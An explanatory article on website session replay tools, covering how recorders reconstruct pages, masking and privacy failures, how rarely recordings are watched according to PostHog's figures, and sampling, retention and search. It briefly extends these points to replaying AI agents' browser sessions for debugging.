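# How session replay tools are used on websites, and what that suggests about reviewing AI agents' sessions

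## What session replay records and who uses it

Session replay records what a visitor does on a website or in an app so that the people who run it can play the visit back later. The playback looks like a video of the page, with the cursor moving, menus opening and text appearing in boxes. FullStory, Hotjar, LogRocket, Microsoft, Sentry and PostHog sell these tools or give them away, and their customers use them mainly to find bugs and to see where people get stuck. The same kind of recording now exists for AI agents, programs that can operate a browser on someone's behalf. Recordings pile up much faster than people can watch them, a problem that website owners have long had and that the people responsible for AI agents now share.

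The basic unit of session replay is the session, one person's continuous visit to a website or app. A session ends when the person leaves or after a set period of inactivity, so someone who looks at a lamp at lunchtime and returns in the evening to buy it has had two sessions. A recording is the stored data of one session, which a player can use to reproduce the visit. Its main part is the event stream, a time-ordered list of the session's clicks, page loads, inputs, errors and network requests.

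### How a recorder works

Most web session replay tools reconstruct the page rather than film the screen. A browser builds a page from a tree of elements (headings, buttons, boxes, images) known as the DOM, or document object model, together with rules that set fonts, colours and positions. The site's owner adds a recording script to the page, which copies the whole tree once and then logs only what changes. Several products use rrweb, a free open-source library, to do this. Datadog's *Session Replay*, the manual for one of them, explains that the recorder logs each page change, mouse movement, click and input with its time, and that at playback the software rebuilds the page and applies the logged events at the right moments.

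Each event in an rrweb recording contains a type number, the event's data and a timestamp in milliseconds, according to the explainer *What is rrweb?* (2025). Type 2 is a full snapshot, and type 3 is an incremental one, which records a change since the last event. A further number inside type 3 events separates changes to the page from mouse movements and other input. An incremental event can't be replayed by itself, so to show the ninth minute of a visit, a player must start from a full snapshot and apply the events that came after it. rrweb therefore lets a site take fresh snapshots at intervals. This also makes triggered recording practical, in which the site keeps a recording only when a chosen trigger, such as an error, occurs.

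Logging changes produces far less data than filming the screen. Datadog expects its recorder to send under 100 kilobytes a minute, so a five-minute visit should come to less than half a megabyte. Most tools aimed at developers also record the browser's console, where a page's code writes its error messages, and the page's network requests to servers, with their timing and whether they succeeded. Mobile apps have no DOM to copy, so Datadog's mobile recorder reduces each screen to a flat stack of rectangles and sends updates only for those that change. In Datadog's example, 78 elements on a shopping screen become 25 rectangles.

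A rebuilt page may be missing some of its content. Cloudflare runs browsers for automated programs and records them with the same library. Its *Session recording* lists what the recordings leave out. Drawings on a canvas element, which include many maps, charts and games, come out blank. Frames that load content from another site stay empty, and a video element appears without the video. A viewer who doesn't know this may mistake a gap in the recording for a fault in the page.

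Other gaps are deliberate. Masking replaces text with asterisks or similar filler before the data leave the visitor's browser. By default rrweb masks only password fields, but a site can also mask other inputs or chosen text, or replace an element with an empty box of the same size. In November 2017, *No boundaries*, by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, showed how badly masking could fail. It studied seven recording companies whose scripts were found on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites. The researchers tested six of the seven on pages of their own, and none hid the text displayed on a page unless the site's developers had labelled it by hand. The pharmacy chain Walgreens had done a lot of this labelling, but its recordings still contained the name of a prescribed drug and, from an earlier page, the patient's full name. The checkout page of the clothing shop Bonobos sent full card numbers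 to the recording company character by character as customers typed.

Some vendors have since reversed the default. Sentry masks all text, images and input unless a developer marks them as safe. Jiang and Vinegar (2023), in *Introducing Session Replay from Sentry*, concede that this makes recordings less faithful. The trade-off is unavoidable, because the person watching might have needed whatever was masked to protect the visitor.

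### One visit as data and as playback

In the invented 31-second session below, a shopper with a discount code reaches the checkout page of a lamp shop that masks everything its visitors type.

| Time | Event stream | In the player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Page load; full snapshot | The checkout page appears, with one lamp, a total and a box for a discount code |
| 2.1 s | Mouse movements, then a scroll | The cursor drifts down, trailing a line, and the page slides up |
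| 6.4 s | Click on the discount box | A mark flashes under the cursor |
| 7.0–9.5 s | Eight input events, content masked | Eight asterisks fill the box |
| 10.2 s | Click on "Apply" | A mark flashes on the button |
| 10.4 s | Network request fails; console error | The page stays as it was; only the side panels show the failure |
| 11.0–12.1 s | Three more clicks on "Apply" | Three quick marks, and still no change |
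| 12.1–26.0 s | No events | Nothing moves |
| 26.0 s | Click on the shop's logo; page load; full snapshot | The home page replaces the checkout |
| 31.0 s | Last event | Playback ends |

Anyone watching this replay can quickly see that the shopper tried a code, the button did nothing, and the shopper gave up. A program reading the event stream doesn't interpret the events this way, but it can find every other session in which a failed request came just before a burst of clicks. Session replay tools treat such a burst as a frustration signal, a possible sign that the visitor is struggling, and use these signals to rank recordings.

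The viewer can also miss things. With the side panels closed, the viewer cannot see the cause. The mask hides the code, so the viewer cannot tell whether the shopper mistyped it. Nor can the viewer tell why the shopper paused for almost 14 seconds. The shopper may have gone to another tab to check the email containing the code, or may have answered the door. The recording is the same in either case because a recording script works only inside its own tab, as Englehardt and colleagues confirm. Many viewers would not notice the pause. The player that comes with rrweb offers two, four and eight times normal speed, and has an optional setting that fast-forwards through any gap longer than ten seconds.

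### Who opens recordings, and on what occasion

Vendors describe a broad audience for session replay. Fullstory (formerly spelled FullStory) lists product, development, marketing and customer support teams. Microsoft's *Clarity Turns 5*, a short history of the company's free tool, gives each profession a task: product managers watch how people navigate a new feature, designers look for points of friction, and developers look for bugs that drive customers away. PostHog's *Session replay*, a page of sales guidance, puts engineers and product teams first and says Hotjar is simpler for marketers who mainly want heatmaps, which are pictures of a page coloured by where people click. These lists describe intended buyers and don't show who actually watches recordings. The reason for watching is a better guide to how a recording gets used. Broadly, people watch to investigate a known complaint or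 error, to explain a puzzling number in a report, or to browse without a question in mind.

Session replay is easiest to use after a complaint or an error, because somebody has already found the problem and usually the session too. A customer writes to support, or error-tracking software reports a crash, and an employee opens the matching recording to see what led up to it. Jiang and Vinegar give the example of a developer at lablab.ai whose server had prepared a different page from the one the browser's code expected. Hundreds of components were involved, and he could not tell whether users noticed anything until one recording showed a duplicate image on the screen at the moment the error appeared. An engineer at Resistbot, another Sentry customer, says that a problem that might once have taken a day now takes 15 minutes. Sentry picked these testimonials to sell its product, so they show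 what a good case looks like but not how common it is. In the same post, the founder of SaRA Health, who sorts incoming errors for a team of five, watches recordings less to diagnose errors than to decide which ones hurt users enough to fix first.

A viewer who starts from a puzzling number knows that something is wrong but not where, and has no particular session in mind. The number usually comes from a funnel, a chart of how many visitors reach each step of a process such as signing up. In PostHog's sketch of the routine, a team sees a drop at the third step, filters for the people who left there, watches five of them and fixes the fault in an afternoon. CXL's *Analyze session recordings*, a guide for people who try to raise sales on websites, starts with busy pages that sell little or that visitors leave at once. It says an hour of watching is enough to find some areas worth investigating,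 after which filters should turn up more sessions like the suspicious ones. That second step deserves more attention than it tends to get, because five recordings can supply a convincing explanation for a drop that mostly has another cause.

Some teams also watch recordings without a specific problem to investigate. Significa (2025), a design studio, encourages its designers, developers and producers to spend at least a couple of hours a week in PostHog, with loose prompts such as whether people need the search bar they keep requesting. The studio reports that recordings reveal points of friction its staff would never have spotted in their design software. Browsing can turn up a failure that no visitor bothered to report and that affected too few people to show up in aggregate numbers. It depends heavily on luck, though, and seems to be the exception. PostHog says that most teams watch when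 something goes wrong, and PostHog's *Nobody watches their session replays* puts the share of recordings that are never opened at about 99.8%.

### From website recorders to agent browsers

Session replay began as a debugging tool. While at the software company SAP, Robert Wenig had found it very hard to reproduce the problems that users reported. In 1999 he co-founded Tealeaf on the idea that a website could have something like an aircraft's cockpit recorder. Tealeaf's software worked at the network level and stored the pages that servers sent out. In 2006, ClickTale pitched the idea to site owners who wanted to improve their pages. Its launch text, which Oz (2006) passed on to a mailing list in *ClickTale*, offered webmasters movies of individual browsing sessions, with every mouse movement, click and keystroke. MediaPost's *New Analytics Tool Lets Publishers Watch User Activity* remarked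 at the time that identity thieves would find such a tool very useful.

Former Google employees in Atlanta launched FullStory in 2014, according to Swapcard's company profile, *FullStory*. Hotjar started the same year and built its product for entrepreneurs and small businesses, according to Contentsquare, the analytics company that later bought it. LogRocket, which released a preview on 30 September 2016, was aimed at programmers. *DVR for JavaScript apps* (Arbesfeld, 2017), by its chief executive, presented it as a video recorder for web applications. Microsoft had used Clarity internally to study behaviour on its search engine Bing, and released it in October 2020, according to PPC Land's *What is Microsoft Clarity*, free and with no cap on traffic. Sentry, whose main product was error tracking, made replay generally available in February 2023 and attached the recordings to its error reports.

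Hotjar is disappearing as a separate product. It merged into the Contentsquare group on 1 July 2025. According to Contentsquare's *CSQ X Hotjar*, customers' old accounts become read-only for 12 months after the move, and then the company deletes them.

The newest buyers are developers of AI agents. An agent session is one run of an AI agent on a task, recorded as its actions, what it saw, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search or a click) and its written text. Agents that work on the web need a browser, which their developers often rent by the session, and the companies that provide these browsers now sell replay with them. Amazon's AgentCore is typical. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* lists page changes, clicks, scrolls, form entries, console messages and network requests, nearly the same data that a website recorder collects. The player lists the agent's clicks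 under "User Actions". A developer can also watch a run live and take over from the agent.

Laminar, a monitoring tool for agents, lines up the recording with a timeline of the agent's model calls, tool calls and browser steps, a record that website visitors can't supply. A developer who notices an odd click in the playback can look up the model call that produced it. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, records every session by default and keeps the recording for 31 days, according to its *Introducing the Session Replay API*. In January 2026 it replaced page reconstruction with screen capture, because rebuilt pages often looked correct while misrepresenting what had happened, as Dhami explained in *This week we fixed the worst part of Browserbase* (2026). Browserbase's sales pitch resembles those for website recorders. *See exactly what your agent did. Fix it before it matters*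 describes a hypothetical developer trying to find out at two in the morning why an agent failed on step 47.

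## How much of what is recorded gets watched

Almost no session recordings get watched, according to the most detailed public figures. PostHog counted what its customers recorded and watched over the 90 days to about 12 August 2026. People opened about 4.2 million of the roughly 2.5 billion recordings from customers' websites, or about one in 600 (0.17%). PostHog left out some 500 million recordings from mobile apps and 52 million with no duration, because it had counted openings only in its web player.

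People who open a recording rarely watch for long. PostHog timed 7.65 million views, counting one each time somebody opened the player and played something. The median view lasted 17 seconds, and two-thirds ended within 30 seconds. The average recording ran for 28 minutes and the median for about five, so 17 seconds at normal speed covers about 1% of an average-length recording and 6% of a median one. There were almost twice as many views as opened recordings, which suggests that people often return to a recording or pass it to a colleague, although some of the extra views may come from mobile apps.

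All these views came from 128,000 people. Half of them opened 12 replays or fewer in the three months, about one a week, while the top 1% opened more than about 800 each. The less active half therefore produced at most a tenth of the views, and the top 1%, about 1,280 people, produced at least an eighth. The heaviest viewer opened 24,649, an average of about 270 a day, including weekends. At 17 seconds each, that would take less than 80 minutes a day, so a diligent person could do it. PostHog's *How to watch recordings* also describes a kiosk mode that plays recordings back to back on an unattended screen, which could produce as many views. PostHog doesn't say whether it excluded this kind of playback from the count.

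### Large customers and small ones

Most of the quantities in the study are badly skewed, and it matters a good deal whether one uses the median or the mean.

| Quantity, over 90 days | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a recording | About 5 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Length of a view | 17 seconds | Not published, because players left open for hours distort it |
| Views per viewer | 12 | About 60 |
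| Recordings per company | About 340 | About 15,000 |

(The last mean follows from PostHog's estimate that the average company captured 1,260 hours, at five minutes a recording.)

PostHog acknowledges in a footnote that a handful of large customers dominate the total, so the 0.17% mostly reflects their use. A shop with ten million visits a quarter would have to open 100,000 recordings to reach 1%, and it has no reason to do so. The median company's share could be many times higher, but PostHog does not publish it. For example, if a company has 340 recordings and its only viewer opens the median 12, it has opened 3.5% of them, about twenty times the overall rate.

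Many small companies probably don't manage even that. If companies averaged about 15,000 recordings each and made 2.5 billion in total, there were about 165,000 companies, which is more than the number of people who watched any recordings. Even if every viewer worked at a different company, over a fifth of the companies had no viewer. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the fraction would be lower if agency staff watched on behalf of several clients. But it is plausible, because PostHog's price list makes the first 5,000 web recordings each month free, so a company that makes 340 in a quarter pays nothing to switch the recorder on and forget about it.

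PostHog's own explanation, that the backlog is "physically unwatchable", is an exaggeration for the median company. PostHog puts that company's backlog at 28 hours, or a little more than two hours a week over 13 weeks. The design studio Significa already asks its staff to spend about that long in PostHog each week.

The 28-hour figure is itself too low, because PostHog multiplied the number of recordings by their median length instead of their mean. At the mean of 28 minutes, 340 recordings would run to 159 hours, or about 12 hours a week. PostHog seems to have used a longer length elsewhere in the same post, where it says its new AI reviewer has covered 1,291,000 recordings and about 447,000 hours of footage, or nearly 21 minutes per recording. Long recordings probably contain a lot of idle time that a player can skip, so the actual viewing time for the median company should fall somewhere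 between two and 12 hours of one person's week. One person could watch that much, so a better explanation of why so few try is that it may not be a sensible use of their time. At the average company, however, even PostHog's low estimate of 1,260 hours would occupy two or three people full time.

### What a 17-second view might be

Some of the short views are surely failures of attention, which is how PostHog presents them, but 17 seconds can also be all a viewer needs. Hotjar's player has a setting called "Jump start", which begins playback at the first action that matches the viewer's filters. A viewer can also jump to an action by clicking it in a list, or send a colleague a link to an exact moment. In the invented lamp-shop session, someone who started at the first click on "Apply" would need only about two seconds to see the button fail and the shopper try it three more times.

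Sorting through a list of recordings also produces many short views. In PostHog's player, pressing a key moves to the next recording. A product manager who rejects five recordings after a few seconds each and then studies the sixth for ten minutes has a median viewing time of a few seconds, despite spending nearly all of the time on one recording. Median viewing time is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people watch the recordings that turn out to matter.

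The 6% figure is probably too low, because some viewers speed up playback. When viewers changed the speed, nearly one in five went straight to eight or 16 times normal. At eight times normal, 17 seconds of viewing covers two and a quarter minutes of a visit. At 16 times, it covers four and a half minutes, almost all of a recording of median length. PostHog doesn't report how many viewers changed the speed, so the figure can't be corrected.

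Better data could settle much of this. It would show where in the recording each view began, whether the viewer came from an error report or a list, and what the viewer did next, such as filing a bug, leaving a comment or skipping to another recording. PostHog's software handles all of these actions, so the company may well be able to collect it. For now, the study is good evidence that people open few recordings and play them briefly, but poor evidence that they were bored.

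### What other vendors report

PostHog stands to gain from the conclusion that people cannot keep up with recordings, since the post ends with an advertisement for Replay Vision, the AI reviewer mentioned above. This commercial interest shows more in the wording than in the counts, which a company can easily make from its own logs. The counts could also be far off without changing the conclusion. If all 128,000 viewers had each opened 800 different recordings, as only the most active 1% did, they would still have opened only 4% of the total.

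No competitor or independent source appears to have published the same count. The closest support comes from a help page where Hotjar asks customers to rate recordings so that its software can learn which ones to list first. Hotjar's stated reason is that many customers "don't have time to watch all their recorded sessions". This passing remark is believable, but it could describe customers who watch half of their recordings as well as those who watch none.

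Companies that sell automated review make stronger claims but give no numbers to support them. Decipher AI's *Of Course You Don't Watch Session Replays* (2024) describes recordings that nobody watches until a customer reports a problem and someone rushes to investigate. PathPilot, promoting a model that turns recordings into summaries and alerts, asserts that most replays go unused. Microsoft, advertising AI summaries in Clarity, warns that even at 12 times normal speed it can take "hours or days to get through each video replay". That cannot be right for an ordinary visit, because a 28-minute recording takes two minutes and 20 seconds at that speed. These companies agree with PostHog, but they are all selling much the same remedy, so their agreement adds little evidence.

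In 2023 the analytics company Heap ran a study that combined a market survey, a customer survey and usage data from its own platform. Heap's *Session Replay* introduces the part on who uses recordings and how. One question was whether teams still hold viewing parties, where colleagues watch replays together. These would slightly affect PostHog's figures, since six people around one screen count as one viewer. Heap's public introduction lists the questions but contains no figures, so the finding that people open a fraction of one percent of recordings rests on one vendor's customers in one quarter. It is hard to doubt that most recordings go unwatched, but the exact percentage may not apply to Hotjar or Fullstory.

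### What an unopened archive is worth

Whether a low opening rate is wasteful depends on what the recordings are for. Suppose one visitor in a thousand complains, and a support worker opens the right recording every time. The company never opens 99.9% of its recordings, a larger share than PostHog found, but replay has done what the company wanted. The company couldn't have saved only the useful recordings, because it didn't know beforehand who would complain. PostHog tells its sales staff that session replay used to be reactive, something people turned to after a complaint, and treats this as a shortcoming to overcome. But reactive use works well for a team that mainly wants to answer complaints.

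Recording far more than anyone watches is also cheap. At PostHog's list prices, which fall from half a cent to 0.15 cents a recording as volume grows, a site with a million web recordings a month pays about $1,700. If its staff open 0.17% of them, each opened recording costs about a dollar. The time saved by the Resistbot engineer who cut a day's work to 15 minutes would have covered the cost of a few hundred opened recordings that helped no one. Staff time is a larger expense than storage, but a company that opens few recordings spends little time on them.

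Keeping recordings also puts visitors at risk, which the price list doesn't reflect. A recording that nobody opens can still leak, and it may contain the kind of medical and card details that Englehardt and colleagues found. A company that keeps everything has to weigh the rare useful recording against the private material in all the others. Keeping everything is easier to justify where masking is strict.

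A recording can't help with a complaint that arrives after it has been deleted. PostHog keeps recordings for one month on its free plan and three months on its paid plan, and it gives customers a list of those due to expire within ten days. PostHog's study measured only 90 days of viewing, but its claim that nobody would "ever" watch 99.8% of recordings is close to correct, because recordings are normally deleted within three months.

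Legal disputes take longer than that. In *Hill v. Quicken Loans Inc* (2020), the US District Court for the Central District of California considered recordings of two website visits that Amanda Hill had made in October and November 2018. Hill had filled in a form about refinancing her mortgage, and later sued the lender Quicken Loans over text messages that she said she had never agreed to receive. Quicken wanted the case to go to private arbitration, arguing that she had accepted terms requiring this by clicking a button at the end of the form and another on a related site a month later. She denied clicking either. Both sites had kept recordings, and witnesses testified about them at hearings in December 2019 and February 2020, more than a year after the visits. Under PostHog's standard retention periods, both recordings would have been deleted long before the hearings.

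The recordings showed Hill moving through the pages and entering her details, but neither showed the decisive click. A witness for the company behind the first site testified that its software would not have saved the recording unless she had clicked, but then admitted that the technology did not capture such clicks perfectly. The court ruled that Quicken had not proved there was an agreement. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that Quicken called no witness from either recording company to explain why the click was missing. One of those companies, ActiveProspect, describes its stored records of web forms as "indisputable evidence of consumer consent". The commentary also raises the possibility that Quicken might have done better without the playbacks, since they fitted Hill's account so well.

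So a recording that nobody has opened for a year can become important, and may turn out to be missing the one second people want to see. A company that relies on its archive for such occasions would do well to open a few recordings beforehand and check that they capture the clicks it expects to need. This requires very little watching, but many companies probably skip it, if a good share of them have nobody watching recordings.

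The argument for keeping unopened recordings has a more serious limit because it depends on somebody complaining. When a failure is silent, meaning that it raises no software error and nobody reports it, nothing directs a viewer to the recordings of it. PostHog is right to worry about silent failures, but its study can't show how common they are. The company deliberately left out rates of rage clicks (bursts of fast clicks in one place) because that data sits in each customer's own account, and an average from PostHog's own site would not have been a guide to anyone else's. How much the companies are missing depends on how many of the unopened recordings contain a visitor in trouble, and that number is unknown.

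## Choosing which sessions to record and keep

A website can be set to record every session, record a random share, or keep only the sessions that set off a trigger. Most sites can combine these methods. The choice matters because reviewers can't recover a session that the site never recorded.

Recording every session is the obvious choice for a small site. PostHog's *Control which sessions to record* advises new customers to start by recording 100% of sessions, discard visits shorter than two seconds, and lower the rate once they know how much they record. Mixpanel, another analytics company, used to recommend starting at 1%, or higher for sites with little traffic, and increasing from there. It now tells developers to test at 100% in a separate project and then adjust.

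These starting points suit different sites. Recording 1% of sessions would have given the median company in PostHog's study three or four recordings in three months, but it would give a site with a million sessions a month 10,000 recordings each month. If that site recorded every session, it would produce about 5.3 terabytes a month, based on the rough average of 5.3 megabytes per replay in New Relic's *Additional information*.

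A random share has the advantage of resembling the traffic it came from. If 3% of sessions contain errors, so will about 3% of the recordings. Its weakness is rare problems. Sentry's *Set Up Session Replay for Remix*, a guide for developers who use the Remix web framework, gives the chance of recording a problem at least once, where r is the share of sessions recorded and n is the number of times the problem occurs:

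chance = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a company records a random 1% of sessions, a problem that occurs in 50 sessions has a 39% chance of appearing in the archive. At 10%, the chance is 99%. The chance of capturing one particular session equals the recording rate, so a company that needs a specific customer's visit can rely on random recording only if it records every session. When Jiang and Vinegar launched Sentry's product, they similarly noted that a team might record thousands of random sessions before it got one that showed the bug it was looking for.

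Triggered recording avoids this problem, but the trigger usually comes after the cause of whatever went wrong. Amplitude's *Capture targeted sessions* describes a recorder that starts only when its condition is met and keeps nothing from before that point. In the invented lamp-shop session, a recorder that started at the failed request would show three useless clicks on "Apply" but not the shopper entering a code.

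Software engineers have the same difficulty with traces, which are records of a single request's path through many servers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues proposed in *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) that every machine keep its recent trace data in its own memory and send it on only when software detects a symptom of a problem. They compared this to a dash-cam that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt. Sentry does much the same in the visitor's browser.

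### Sentry's one-minute buffer

Sentry's customers set a session rate for all sessions and an error rate for sessions in which an error occurs. The suggested values are 10% and 100%. The Remix guide calls them "starting values, not a recommendation", although Sentry's *Understanding Sessions for Remix* labels the same numbers "Recommended default".

When a session starts, the recording script first applies the session rate. One session in ten goes into session mode, in which the script records from the beginning and sends everything to Sentry. The other nine go into buffer mode. The script still records continuously, but it sends nothing and keeps only the last 60 seconds, in about two to five megabytes of the browser's memory. If an error occurs, the script applies the error rate. At 100%, it always uploads the buffered minute, then records and sends the rest of the session. If no error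 occurs, the data never leave the browser. This protects visitors' privacy and saves the site money, though the visitor's device does the recording in both modes.

Developers can add their own triggers to this scheme:

- **By user:** the site uploads the buffer and keeps recording whenever a member of a chosen group, such as its own employees, logs in.
- **By page:** recording starts when a visitor reaches a page that the developers suspect is faulty.
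- **By support request:** opening the help window uploads the last minute, and the site attaches the replay's ID to the support ticket.

A developer could also use rage clicks or dead clicks (clicks that change nothing on the page) as triggers. Someone running AI agents could use failed tool calls. The support trigger helps only when the customer complains during the visit. For complaints that arrive days later, Sentry suggests recording a larger share of sessions from the people most likely to get in touch, such as paying customers.

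When errors trigger recording, a harmless error on a popular page, perhaps caused by a browser extension, can fill the archive with nearly identical recordings. Sentry advises customers to exclude such errors before lowering the share of error sessions they record, because a lower share might also discard the recording of a rare error that somebody needs. Rollbar, another error-tracking company, lets customers set a different rate for each level of severity. Its example keeps recordings of every critical error, half of the ordinary ones and a tenth of the warnings. By default, Rollbar stops recording five seconds after the trigger, which is often too soon to show whether the visitor recovered or gave up.

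### What remains of 100,000 sessions

Suppose a site has 100,000 sessions in a month, and 3,000 of them contain an error. At Sentry's suggested rates, the site would keep all 3,000 and a tenth of the other 97,000, or 9,700. Errors would then appear in 23.6% of the 12,700 recordings, compared with 3% of all sessions. Anyone who browsed the recordings without knowing the settings would conclude that nearly a quarter of visits contain an error.

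The standard correction is to weight each recording by one divided by its chance of being kept. An error session was certain to be kept, so it counts once. A session without an error had a one-in-ten chance, so it counts ten times, standing in for itself and nine others that the site didn't keep. The estimated share of sessions with errors is then:

(3,000 × 1) ÷ (3,000 × 1 + 9,700 × 10) = 3,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3%

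The site probably knew its error rate already. Weighting is more useful for things people can learn only by watching sessions, such as how many visitors misread a price.

The weights must reflect both of Sentry's sampling rates. If the sampling rate for errors were 50%, a session with one error would have a 10% chance of being selected at the start and, if it wasn't, a 50% chance when the error occurred. Its total chance would be 55%, so its weight would be about 1.8. A session with several errors would have a higher chance, because the script draws again at each error.

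Each recording has a label showing whether it came from the buffer, so an analyst can check the estimate by excluding the buffered recordings. That leaves a plain 10% sample of about 10,000 sessions, some 300 of them with errors, which again gives 3%. This estimate is less precise because it uses only a tenth of the error sessions, but it avoids a problem described in a Sentry support article. Sentry's filters can discard an error after the browser has uploaded the recording, which then appears to contain no error. An analyst who weighted recordings by whether they appeared to contain an error would count that recording ten times.

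Weighting also fails when the chance that a session was kept is unknown, as happens when a site exceeds its quota. Sentry then tells browsers to stop sending recordings, and they drop new ones. The Remix guide gives the example of a site with 8,000 sessions a day, errors in 3% of them, and a budget of 10,000 recordings a month. It calculates that the suggested rates would produce 31,200 recordings, but this counts 720 error sessions twice, so the correct total is 30,480. With either total, the site would use up its budget on the tenth day and, unless it paid for more, would have no recordings of a fault introduced on the 20th. Lowering the session rate to 1% would bring the site within budget.

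### Failures without a trigger

Suppose that 1,000 of the 97,000 sessions without errors contain a silent failure, such as a discount code that the page accepts but never applies. These failures don't trigger an upload, so the tool keeps only the sessions sampled at the session rate, about 100 of the 1,000. The table compares this result with the results of other settings for the same traffic.

| Setting | Recordings kept | With errors | With silent failures | Errors as share of archive |
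|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Random 10% | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 3% |
| Random 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 3% |
| All errors, nothing else | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All errors, 10% of the rest | 12,700 | 3,000 | 100 | 23.6% |
| All errors, 1% of the rest | 3,970 | 3,000 | 10 | 75.6% |

The last row is close to an example in Mixpanel's current manual, which combines a 1% baseline with every session in which a checkout error occurs. Compared with Sentry's suggested rates, it produces an archive less than a third the size but keeps only a tenth as many silent failures. Keeping only sessions with errors loses all the silent failures, and weighting can't correct for that because those sessions had no chance of being kept.

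At Sentry's sampling rates, weighting the 100 silent failures left in the archive gives an estimate of the original 1,000, but only after somebody has recognised them as failures. The archive has 30 error sessions for every silent failure, compared with three in the original traffic. If the staff opened one recording in 600, as PostHog's customers did, they would watch about 21 and, picking at random, have roughly a 15% chance of seeing even one silent failure.

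A failure can also go unreported because of how programmers wrote the page. Sentry automatically captures errors that the page's code does not handle, but developers have to report the others themselves. If the lamp shop's code had caught the failed request and carried on, the shopper would have had the same experience, but Sentry might have uploaded nothing.

### Causes older than the buffer

Even when an error triggers an upload, its cause may have occurred more than a minute earlier. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to problems that software can detect and whose symptoms appear soon after the cause. For servers, they expect a memory of tens of seconds to be enough. People on websites are much slower. A shopper might choose the wrong delivery country, spend three minutes filling in an address, and then run into an error. The buffered recording would start partway through the address,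 so the mistake would be visible only if the session were among the 10% recorded from the beginning. Weighting can't solve this problem, because it only corrects for sessions that are missing entirely.

Replay vendors don't seem to have published how often customers look for a recording that the settings discarded. The best available measurement comes from server traces at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 30 days, an average of 27.17% of engineers' trace lookups failed because sampling had discarded the trace. This happened even though Alibaba was selecting some traces at random when requests started and others after requests finished. In one case, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have known at the time would matter.

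The figure may not apply to session replay, where people often start from the recordings they have rather than look for a particular visit. The researchers were also presenting a competing system. Still, more than a quarter of lookups failed at a company that had put some thought into what to keep, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting what they will need.

Huang and colleagues solved this by storing a compact outline of every request and full details for only some. Websites can do something similar by logging the events of every session and recording only a share of sessions for playback. By default, Datadog logs every session and records no replays until the site chooses a rate. With such a log, a site can count its errors without weights and can see what a customer clicked even when there is no replay.

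### How long recordings last

Deleting recordings is also a way of choosing which to keep, and most tools delete them based only on age. Sentry keeps free customers' recordings for 30 days and paying customers' for 90, according to its *Data Retention Periods*. Hotjar keeps recordings for 365 days on every plan, and PostHog offers its largest customers up to five years, according to its *Replay recording retention*. Mixpanel's default is 30 days, but its *Custom Retention Windows for Session Replay* (2025) announced that large customers could choose anything from a week to a year. Some had wanted a shorter period because of regulations, and others a longer one for difficult support cases.

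Datadog also deletes replays after 30 days unless somebody picks one out to keep for 15 months. This works well for keeping evidence of a known bug, but someone has to notice the recording before it is deleted. By default, Datadog keeps records of AI agents' work in live use for only 15 days, according to its *Data Retention Periods*.

Microsoft's Clarity selects recordings at random at this stage. According to Microsoft's *Recordings overview*, it keeps all recordings for 30 days and then keeps a sample for up to 13 months. The sample is 1% of each day's recordings or ten a day, whichever is more. A day with 2,000 sessions leaves 20 recordings, and each should count 100 times. A day with 500 leaves ten, and each should count 50 times. Clarity also keeps recordings that staff have marked as favourites, but an analyst should leave them out of these calculations unless the random selection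 would have kept them anyway. In the example month, a team that discovered the silent failure before the 30 days were up could look for all 1,000 cases, while a team that discovered it later would have about ten.

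## Searching for sessions that answer a question

Replay tools index sessions by who visited, what they did and what went wrong, so someone with a question can usually go straight to one recording or a shorter list. The search may return a single session if the question is about a known customer's complaint, or thousands if it is about a fall in sales.

### From a complaint or an error to one recording

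The most direct way to find a relevant session is to start from a support ticket. LogRocket's *Zendesk* explains how to connect the replay tool to Zendesk, a program companies use to handle customers' requests for help. When a ticket arrives, LogRocket looks for sessions under the same email address. If it finds any, it adds a note with a link that only support staff can see. LogRocket can match by user ID instead, but either way the site must have identified the visitor to LogRocket. A shopper who gave up at the lamp shop's checkout without logging in would be much harder to find.

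*How Datadog's Technical Solutions team uses RUM, Session Replay, and Error Tracking* (Sohn and Mooney, 2022) describes a similar button that Datadog's support team built into its own ticket system. Customers often leave out the steps that led to a problem, and some can't send a screen recording because of their employer's security rules. In one case, a customer got an error message when opening a saved view of a dashboard. The staff found the error in the replay, looked it up in Datadog's error tracker, and learned that it had occurred 224 times in 96 sessions, on a newer version of the code. The replay explained the customer's complaint, but the staff needed the error tracker to learn that many other sessions had the same problem.

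If a customer has visited several times, the time of the complaint helps to pick out the right session. It also helps to know what a session's listed time refers to. Hotjar lists the time the visit ended, in the viewer's time zone, according to its *Recordings Playback List Guide*.

Developers more often start from an error report, which links to a replay of a session where the error occurred. Sentry recommends comparing several affected sessions to see whether they share a browser, a release (a particular version of the site's code) or a failed request. A search for `count_errors:>0 release:1.2.3` lists the sessions with errors in one release. Rare errors can be harder to find from a menu. Clarity's menu, for example, lists only the top 500 script errors, according to Microsoft's *Filters overview*.

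### From a number to a group of sessions

When many visitors leave at the same step, the viewer can choose from their sessions. In PostHog, clicking a point on a funnel chart opens recordings of the people who continued or of those who left. Hotjar customers can also build the group by hand. Hotjar's *How Can I Find Drop Offs from a User Flow* combines a filter for sessions that reached the order page with another for sessions that never reached the confirmation page. This search can include some buyers, because a shopper who comes back later to pay starts a new session.

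Datadog's *Diagnose Funnel Drop-Offs with Session Replay* gives an example in which the share of visitors who click the main button on a landing page falls from about 60% to 35% in five days. The guide narrows down who is leaving before turning to replays. Of every 100 visitors, 65 now leave without clicking, but about 40 would have left anyway. Only 25 of the 65, or 38%, are leaving because of whatever changed, so most recordings of people who left would show the usual reasons for leaving. A viewer could easily blame the fall on something that had always put people off. Narrowing down the group first makes this mistake less likely, as does watching some visitors from before the fall or some who did click.

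To study a new release, a viewer can filter sessions by version in Sentry or use Hotjar to compare sessions from before and after the change. An experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because the site shows both versions to similar visitors during the same period. Statsig's *Watch Session Replays* describes filtering recordings by the experiment a visitor was in, and Datadog lets people open replays for each version from the experiment's results page.

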